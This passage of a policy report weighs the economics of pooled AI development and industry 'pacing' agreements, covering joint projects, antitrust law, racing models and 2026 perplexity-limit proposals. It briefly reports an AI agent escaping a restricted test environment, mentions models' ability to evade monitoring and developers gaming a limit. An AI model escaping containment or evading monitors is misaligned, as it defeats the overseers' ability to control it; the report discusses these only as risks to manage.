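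They argue that private developers mostly copy one another's strategies, and propose that the institution run three to ten programmes on neglected approaches rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods. One programme might study how to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour, and another how to understand what happens inside a model. If the companies are all trying the same things, a different approach is worth more than another copy of theirs. The institution would still train large models, partly to gain experience and partly to earn money, though this would repeat known work.

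Under the blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues, member governments would control strategy and an executive director would control daily decisions. Companies could advise but not vote. The institution would release its first models openly. Once models became too dangerous for open release, it would license them to approved companies, which would run them for customers. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers.

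This plan would also fail part of Hoos and Irgens's test, because it accepts private money and would probably be a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership under EU law, in which the Commission might have a tie-breaking vote. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer that form because it could start quickly, hire flexibly and sell licences.

Juijn and colleagues say that if the research fails, the institution could recover most of its infrastructure investment by renting out the chips. This is true only for a while, because chips and networking make up €18 billion of the €24.5 billion in capital costs, and Petropoulos and colleagues expect AI chips to last about four years. The institution would also need new funding after the first three years to stay competitive.

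### One project instead of several

Other plans would bring existing developers into a single project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, describes a plan that would merge the frontier work of many countries and companies into one civilian project. Brundage compares AI development today to a world in which one person has to construct each building because builders aren't allowed to team up or don't trust each other. The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes a version that moves all frontier training to one facility.

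*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining projects and eventually make agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would be the main reason to join. A separate treaty would stop countries from importing such chips unless they regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard. Belfield expects a frontier data centre to need about 5 gigawatts by 2030, with total investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and argues that only the richest companies and states could pay for it.

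MacAskill proposes nine founding members: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would agree to ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to do the work. Other countries that also stopped training frontier models would get cheap access, a share of the equity and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

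MacAskill wants the project's training runs to be three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. The project isn't designed to save compute, but it could still use fewer resources than the present race. In the earlier example, five developers each spend $10 billion on research. Suppose $1 billion of that goes to a final training run. If all five duplicate half of their other research, a single project could do that research for $27 billion instead of $45 billion. Even with a $10 billion final run, the total would be $37 billion instead of $50 billion. If only a fifth is duplicated, the total would be about $48 billion and the saving would nearly disappear. A larger final run would probably need larger experiments too, which would reduce the saving further.

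### What has been built?

The best-known shared model is BLOOM. More than 1,000 volunteer researchers from dozens of countries took part in BigScience, a collaboration organised by the company Hugging Face. They trained BLOOM in 2022 on 384 chips of a French public supercomputer, using a compute grant worth about €3 million. Google's PaLM, announced three months before BLOOM's release, used more than six times as much training compute. BLOOM did no better in English than GPT-3, which was two years older, but it covered 46 languages and anyone could download it.

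BLOOM gave many universities a large model that none of them could have trained alone, but it also repeated some of Meta's work. Two months earlier, Meta had published OPT-175B, an open imitation of GPT-3 with almost as many parameters as BLOOM. BLOOM wasn't a complete duplicate, because Meta had trained OPT-175B mostly on English and gave it only to approved researchers. Still, both groups paid to learn how to train a model of that size, as OpenAI had before them.

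Switzerland has a more permanent arrangement, the Swiss AI Initiative, which ETH Zurich and EPFL lead. Over 800 researchers at more than ten institutions share about 20 million chip-hours a year on a public supercomputer called Alps, the equivalent of about 2,300 chips running all year. OpenAI was using more than 700 times as much capacity at the end of 2025.

In September 2025 the initiative released Apertus, an open-weight model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training the larger version took about 6 million chip-hours, or roughly $12 million at $2 per chip-hour. Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate of $480 million for training xAI's Grok 4, released two months earlier. Apertus 70B scored about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, on the Apertus developers' average of general language tests. It was well behind the frontier models of the time, such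 as GPT-5.

If ten institutions had split those 20 million hours equally, each would have needed about three years to train Apertus 70B. Sharing therefore made the project possible, but it didn't save compute worldwide, because Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 70B with the same number of parameters and about the same amount of text, and had let anyone download it. The Swiss researchers got things that Meta didn't offer, including open training data and text from over 1,000 languages. Whether these were worth the extra training run depends on how much people use them.

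The frontier developers share much less with one another. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which funds safety research and lets its members exchange some information about risks. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Outside testers can find problems that a company's own staff would miss, but neither company had to reveal how it trains its models.

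None of these projects shows that sharing has reduced the total cost of frontier research. Nobody has compared what the projects spent with what their members would have spent separately, and none of them replaced a frontier developer's own programme.

### Would a new project add to the race?

A partnership of mid-sized powers would be one more competitor unless existing developers joined it or stopped. In the earlier contest, where the prize grows with the square root of total spending, a sixth equal rival would raise the total only from $81 billion to $84 billion, because the other five would each cut their spending from about $16 billion to $14 billion. Real developers might not cut back, especially if they saw a government-backed rival as a reason to hurry. The new project might also keep spending when a company would give up, because its members care about independence as well as profit.

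A new project could still reduce duplication in other ways. If it published its methods, the companies could skip some of their own experiments. It could also replace several national programmes, if governments were willing to end them. That might be hard, because each government would want its own companies and researchers to benefit. Juijn and colleagues expect pressure to spread the computers across all member countries and warn that this would make training much less efficient.

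MacAskill and Belfield would avoid adding a competitor by bringing existing developers into a shared project. But merging leading companies is much harder than founding a new laboratory. A developer that expected to win would have to give up its independence, and every developer would have a reason to withhold its best methods. MacAskill proposes offering companies contracts, larger training runs and the chance to buy equity. The plan would still depend mainly on the ban on training outside the project, because without it a company could take the shared findings and keep racing.

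### Would one project have too much power?

The same ban would remove the competitors that now limit what any one developer can do. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that this is the main reason to oppose a single Western project. Their best guess is that such a project would probably do more harm than good, though they call this very uncertain.

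Today, if a developer hides a dangerous fault or trains a model to serve its owners' interests, rivals have the skill and motive to expose it. Competition also forces developers to sell good models at low prices. A single project could restrict its best models to a few people, and it would work closely with the US government. Hadshar and Davidson think that, in the worst case, a small group could use its control of very capable AI to take over a country.

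Rules could reduce the danger. The project could publish its risk assessments, accept a ban on lobbying or owning media companies, and let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold, because a monopoly may lose nothing by breaking them, especially once it has the most powerful AI. A company with competitors, by contrast, has to keep selling good models or lose its customers.

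MacAskill shares this worry and tries to give members physical control as well as votes. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could use it.

The votes are a weaker check. The US would have 52%, so it could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other eight founders would have 15% between them, so all nine together would have 67%, just enough for a two-thirds majority. But companies could buy up to 23% of the equity, and their shares wouldn't carry votes. If they bought all of it and only the other shares counted, the US would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then reach two-thirds without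 any ally, unless the rules fixed its vote at 52%. The only real limit would be the requirement that six founders agree.

These safeguards do more to prevent one country from controlling AGI than to prevent the project itself from doing so. A coalition could still deny everyone else access, and shutting down a data centre helps only if the founders notice the abuse in time. The objection applies much less to the European and Oxford plans, which would add an independent developer, or to shared hardware.

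### How might China respond?

Pooling American compute could give the US a larger lead over China, and so more time to slow down when safety required it. Hadshar and Davidson warn that China might respond by combining its own projects, trying harder to steal models or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. The US could then find it politically harder to pause, because the project would have been created partly to beat China. Slower decisions might also delay the pooled project.

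China might gain less than the US from combining research, since its leading developers already share many of their methods. But its government could also add chips and money. If a Western pool sped up by six months and China did the same, the West would gain no lead and both sides would have spent more.

The effect on theft is equally uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money for security, but it would also be a more valuable target. Governments could instead require strong security at several companies, which would avoid the monopoly.

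MacAskill would encourage China to join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly for that reason. China would get a share of the benefits without winning the race. But it would have to make large concessions, stopping its own frontier training and trusting a project in which the US had most of the votes.

### Does competition law stand in the way?

Companies sometimes cite competition law as a reason not to cooperate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how American law would treat different kinds of cooperation. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

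Felstead focuses on safety research and expects that most joint testing, incident reports and joint model development would survive an antitrust challenge. The risk rises when the companies also agree on what to sell. If OpenAI and Anthropic avoided duplication by agreeing that one would sell only to consumers and the other only to businesses, the agreement would probably be illegal, even if it saved billions of dollars. An agreement to pause development could count as a limit on output, although a legally required pause would not.

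US antitrust law already gives joint research some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in a narrower form in 1984, requires courts to judge research ventures by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. If companies register a venture with the government and later lose an antitrust suit over it, they owe damages equal to the harm it caused instead of the usual three times that amount. The act doesn't protect agreements about prices or markets, or the exchange of commercial information that the research doesn't need.

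A pooled project could therefore have a legal basis if it kept to research and its members sold their products separately. But engineers who see a rival's unreleased model may learn when it will go on sale, which could help the companies avoid competing.

Felstead also blames uncertainty. In December 2024 the two federal competition agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between rivals, which had been in force since 2000. The guidelines described "safety zones" where the agencies would normally not object. One covered companies with no more than 20% of a market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could replace it. A project by two of the five frontier developers might have met the second test, since three rivals would have remained outside it, but a project that included all five could not.

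Felstead suggests the agencies issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research. Congress could also allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, or copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would give the same protection to companies that share information about the risks of frontier models. These exemptions would help developers share safety findings, but they wouldn't cover a general agreement to pool commercial research.

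Under existing law, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned venture. A favourable reply would remove some of the legal risk, but customers and competitors could still sue.

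## Would developing in stages cost less than racing?

Developers could also keep their separate laboratories and agree on a slower pace. In staged development, they would make their models more capable in agreed steps and meet a condition, such as passing a safety test, before each one. Most people who propose this want to reduce the risk of a disaster, but it might also save money, because a developer with more time can learn from one experiment before paying for the next and may be able to buy computing power more cheaply.

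### Why haste costs money

Suppose a developer has ten ideas for solving a problem and needs only one that works. Each idea takes three months and $100 million to test and has a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 97% whatever the schedule, but the cost varies a lot:

| Schedule | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at once | $1 billion | 3 months |
| Five, then the other five if needed | $584 million | 3.5 months |
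| One at a time | $324 million | 9.7 months |

Testing in two batches saves $416 million and takes only two weeks longer on average. A racing developer might still not wait, because the delay could reduce its sales. Anthropic's sales were about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026, so losing a sixth of them during those two weeks would cancel the saving.

Haste also makes companies buy when prices are high. Anthropic's rent for SpaceX's Colossus 1, for example, works out at about $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, almost twice the highest rate Epoch AI considered plausible for training runs in 2024 and 2025.

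Waiting is also valuable when a company doesn't yet know whether an investment will be profitable. Suppose a $10 billion data centre is equally likely to be worth $16 billion or $6 billion, and the company will find out which in a year. Building now earns $1 billion on average. Waiting, and building only if the centre will be worth $16 billion, earns $3 billion on average. But if there is an 80% chance that a rival would take the market during that year, waiting earns only $0.6 billion on average, and the company should build now. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan makes a similar argument about the US and China, which are speeding up AI investment even though the usual theory of investment under uncertainty predicts that they would wait.

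### What would a $1 billion training run cost a year later?

On the earlier estimates, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and a dollar buys about 1.4 times as many operations as the year before. Together, these cut the cost of training to that level by a factor of about 4.2 a year, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $240 million a year from now and $57 million in two years.

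Most of that fall comes from research, and somebody has to pay for it. If one developer waits while its rivals continue, it may get the full benefit. If all of them wait, the result depends on how much research they keep doing:

| What the developers do for a year | Cost of the run afterwards |
|---|---|
| One waits and learns everything its rivals discover | $240 million |
| All wait, and halve their research | $330 million |
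| All wait, and stop their research | $710 million |

(The middle row assumes that research speed grows as the square root of spending.)

The research also costs far more than the run. If final training runs take 10% to 20% of research compute spending, a $1 billion run comes with $4 billion to $9 billion of other research compute. Saving a few hundred million dollars on one run would not justify paying for another year of research at that scale.

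A developer could save more by spreading the experiments out. Suppose it needs $9 billion of experiments and a $1 billion run, and takes two years over them instead of one. With chips 1.4 times as cost-effective in the second year, the total falls from $10 billion to about $8.4 billion. It might fall further if early results made some later experiments unnecessary. The saving would be smaller if the developer kept its whole staff for both years, and it would disappear if compute stayed as expensive as it was in 2026. (If every developer slowed down, though, the price of compute would probably fall.)

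These savings have to be set against what customers lose by waiting for better models. If five developers each postponed a $1 billion run by a year, they would save at most $3.8 billion. Customers were paying Anthropic and OpenAI at a rate of $108 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If a year's improvement in models is worth more than 3.5% of that, the delay costs more than it saves. It probably is, because METR found that the length of tasks that models can complete was growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, so a year's delay now gives up more progress than it once did.

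If the only goal is to save money, then a long delay looks poor, but a short one that lets developers read the first results before paying for the next experiments looks much better.

### When would rivals slow down by themselves?

The risk of a disaster gives companies another reason to slow down, because a disaster could end their profits too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when this is enough, without government involvement, to stop two companies from racing.

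Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. While the more capable company's technology is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, each company's profit is proportional to

e^(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The company gains from its own progress at rate α and loses from its rival's at rate β, which measures business stealing. If both "pace", they advance at speed g, level with safety research, and run no risk.

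For example, let α be 0.4, β be 0.3 and g be 0.5. If both companies race, their profits grow by 10% a year until a disaster happens. If both pace, their profits grow by 5% a year with no risk, so together they would prefer to pace once the yearly risk exceeds 5%. But if one company is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing to half speed would reduce its profit growth by 20 percentage points, so it keeps racing unless the risk exceeds 20%.

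| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | Outcomes that neither company would leave alone |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both race |
| 5% to 20% | Both race, or both pace |
| Above 20% | Both pace |

In general, the two thresholds are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. (When risk grows as the companies get further ahead of safety research, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an equivalent constant risk.) The middle range exists because of business stealing. In that range, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing loses only 1.5% of its expected profit, but that is enough to keep it racing.

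Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises to 0.75, the thresholds fall to 2.5% and 10%, because companies give up less growth by staying level with safety research. But if safety research is too far behind at the start, a leader may race forever, since waiting for it to catch up would take too long.

These results are about risk. Development is free in the model, so it can't show how much money pacing would save, though adding a cost would presumably make racing less attractive. The companies in the model care only about their own profits. A company that also cared about harm to others would slow down at a lower level of risk.

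### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Developers use their best models internally before releasing them, so a company could break an agreement without its rivals noticing. In the example, a company that secretly races for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress, which its rival can't easily undo.

Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long a company can hide its progress before cheating becomes worthwhile. They again assume that the risk stays constant over time and that the discount rate is 20%. If the yearly risk is 6%, pacing is sustainable only if rivals discover each other's progress within about five months. If the yearly risk is 10%, they can take more than two years, because a company that cheats has more to fear from the race it would start.

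Independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. This needn't give away research methods. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the missing evidence. Anthropic now plans to admit evaluators from several organisations. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing three measures: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The compute figures would help show whether a slowdown was saving anything.

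Transparency can backfire when trust is limited. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies that can't restart once they stop. Each would like its rival to stop first. If a company can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it has less reason to stop first itself. At intermediate levels of trust, slightly faster detection can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened, although very fast detection restores it. If neither company trusts the other to stop, they race until disaster.

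### Do more rivals make the race riskier?

The number of companies matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide a fixed amount of resources between speed, which raises their chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more companies, they put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

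When enough companies compete to build AGI, they all race even though each expects a net loss. Suppose the winner gains $100 billion, but AGI also exposes every company to an expected loss of $30 billion, whether or not it took part. Three equal companies each expect to gain about $3 billion. Five each expect to lose $10 billion, because a one-in-five chance of the $100 billion is worth only $20 billion. All five still race, because a company that dropped out while the others continued would face the same $30 billion loss with no chance of winning. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* suggests this could explain why executives warn about AI and call for regulation while spending billions to build it.

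In this model, giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are few enough companies that racing is still worthwhile for them, but more dangerous if there are more. A limit on compute could therefore save money and still raise the risk, if companies responded by cutting safety work first. One company can improve matters by credibly committing to go slower, since its rivals then slow down too.

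In the model, all companies compete for the same prize, and no business continues after the race. This fits a race to a single decisive breakthrough better than today's market.

Governments face a similar problem. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Both may accelerate even when both would be better off at the normal pace. Cooperation becomes more stable when the countries believe that the downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of getting it first.

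### The pacing proposals of 2026

AI executives say they face this problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Hassabis said he thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, signed it, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement doesn't call for a pause. Axios' *AI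 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

In September, Amodei called for slowing capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Pachocki wrote the same month that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". So a developer can pause without an agreement, at least briefly, but one short pause after an incident is little evidence of whether companies could keep to a slower pace for years.

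By October the industry had discussed at least three ways of pacing AI development, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented to his staff (The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own plan. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

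Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the principle would rule out some development if companies followed it. But nobody can tell whether companies are following it without a numerical limit and someone to check compliance.

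### Is perplexity a good limit?

The plan's suggested metric is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and equals e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute limit. More efficient use of compute seems to be a large part of the recent acceleration, according to a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A compute limit would not cover these gains, but a perplexity limit would cover those that improve pretraining.

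A perplexity limit would have to be set very carefully. Under the scaling formula with a floor of 1.7, 10²⁶ operations give a perplexity of 6.05 and 10²⁷ give 5.87, so lowering the limit by 3% would allow ten times as much compute.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, welcomed the idea of shared measures and raised three objections to using loss as the limit.

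The first is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower, at 137 against 149, so a limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

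Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

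Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite if the test text contained one. They think auditors would catch anything so crude, and they still support the proposal as a start.

Their larger worry is what they call an overhang. During a slowdown, companies may keep finding better methods without using them in a frontier model. After a year at the rates used earlier, a $1 billion run would have 4.2 times as much effective compute as before. If the limit then disappeared, or one company broke it, capability could jump. Each kind of slowdown has a version of this problem:

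| What developers hold back | Likely saving | What builds up meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing finished models | Little, since they still train them | Unreleased abilities |
| Pretraining beyond a set perplexity | Part of the cost of final runs | Better methods |
| Compute for capabilities research | Compute for other uses | Compute that can quickly return |
| Research into better pretraining | Many experiments | Cheaper chips |

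The second and third rows would save less if developers moved the compute into reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit both the largest runs and research into pretraining methods. Limiting both would probably save the most money, because experiments cost more than final runs, but it would be harder to check and would delay useful discoveries.

A jump after the limit ended would give customers back some of the progress they had missed, but it could also undo much of the slowdown's safety benefit.

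### Would agreed limits protect the leading companies?

Fudenberg and Koh note that critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. This warning is worth taking seriously because, as in the earlier model of release timing, developers could earn more if they all released models less often, while their customers waited longer for improvements.

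The cost of following the rules could also keep new companies out. If proving that a model is safe cost $50 million, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's yearly sales at its third-quarter rate, but half the yearly sales of a company with $100 million in sales. Stricter rules for open-weight models could remove some of the cheapest competitors as well.

But a limit on capability alone might do the opposite. If the leaders couldn't go beyond a certain level, the cost of reaching it would keep falling as long as methods kept improving and spreading. More companies could then offer equally good models, which would push prices towards the cost of serving them. So whether an agreement protects the leaders depends on whether it makes the limit harder for others to reach. Critics should worry more about expensive licences and a ban on open weights than about a limit that applies equally to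 everyone.

The companies' support for pacing is weak evidence either way. They could support common rules because they fear a disaster, because the rules would spare them an expensive race, or for both reasons. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power.

### Saving money and reducing risk are separate benefits

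A slowdown could make AI safer without saving money, because companies have already bought chips and signed long contracts for compute that they must pay for even during a pause. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute this year and half of that goes to research, stopping all its research for a week would leave about $480 million worth of compute idle or available for other work. Serving users might be a good use for it, because capacity is scarce, but OpenAI's compute bill would stay the same. Testing, monitoring and outside evaluators would add to its expenses.

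A slowdown could also save money without making AI safer, if developers ran fewer experiments but did no more safety work with the extra time.

If the risk of catastrophe is at all serious, the safety benefit of developing in stages could be far larger than any saving. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, or about $34 trillion for the US population. At that rate, lowering the risk by one-hundredth of a percentage point is worth $340 billion, far more than the $14 billion to $35 billion a year that pooled research might save. Jones also notes that the US gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

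The same reasoning can count against delay. If slower AI progress meant that a treatment saving 10,000 lives a year arrived one year later, the loss would be $100 billion. Nobody knows how much a given slowdown would lower the risk. That would depend on how much safety research the developers did with the extra time, and on whether companies outside the agreement slowed down too.
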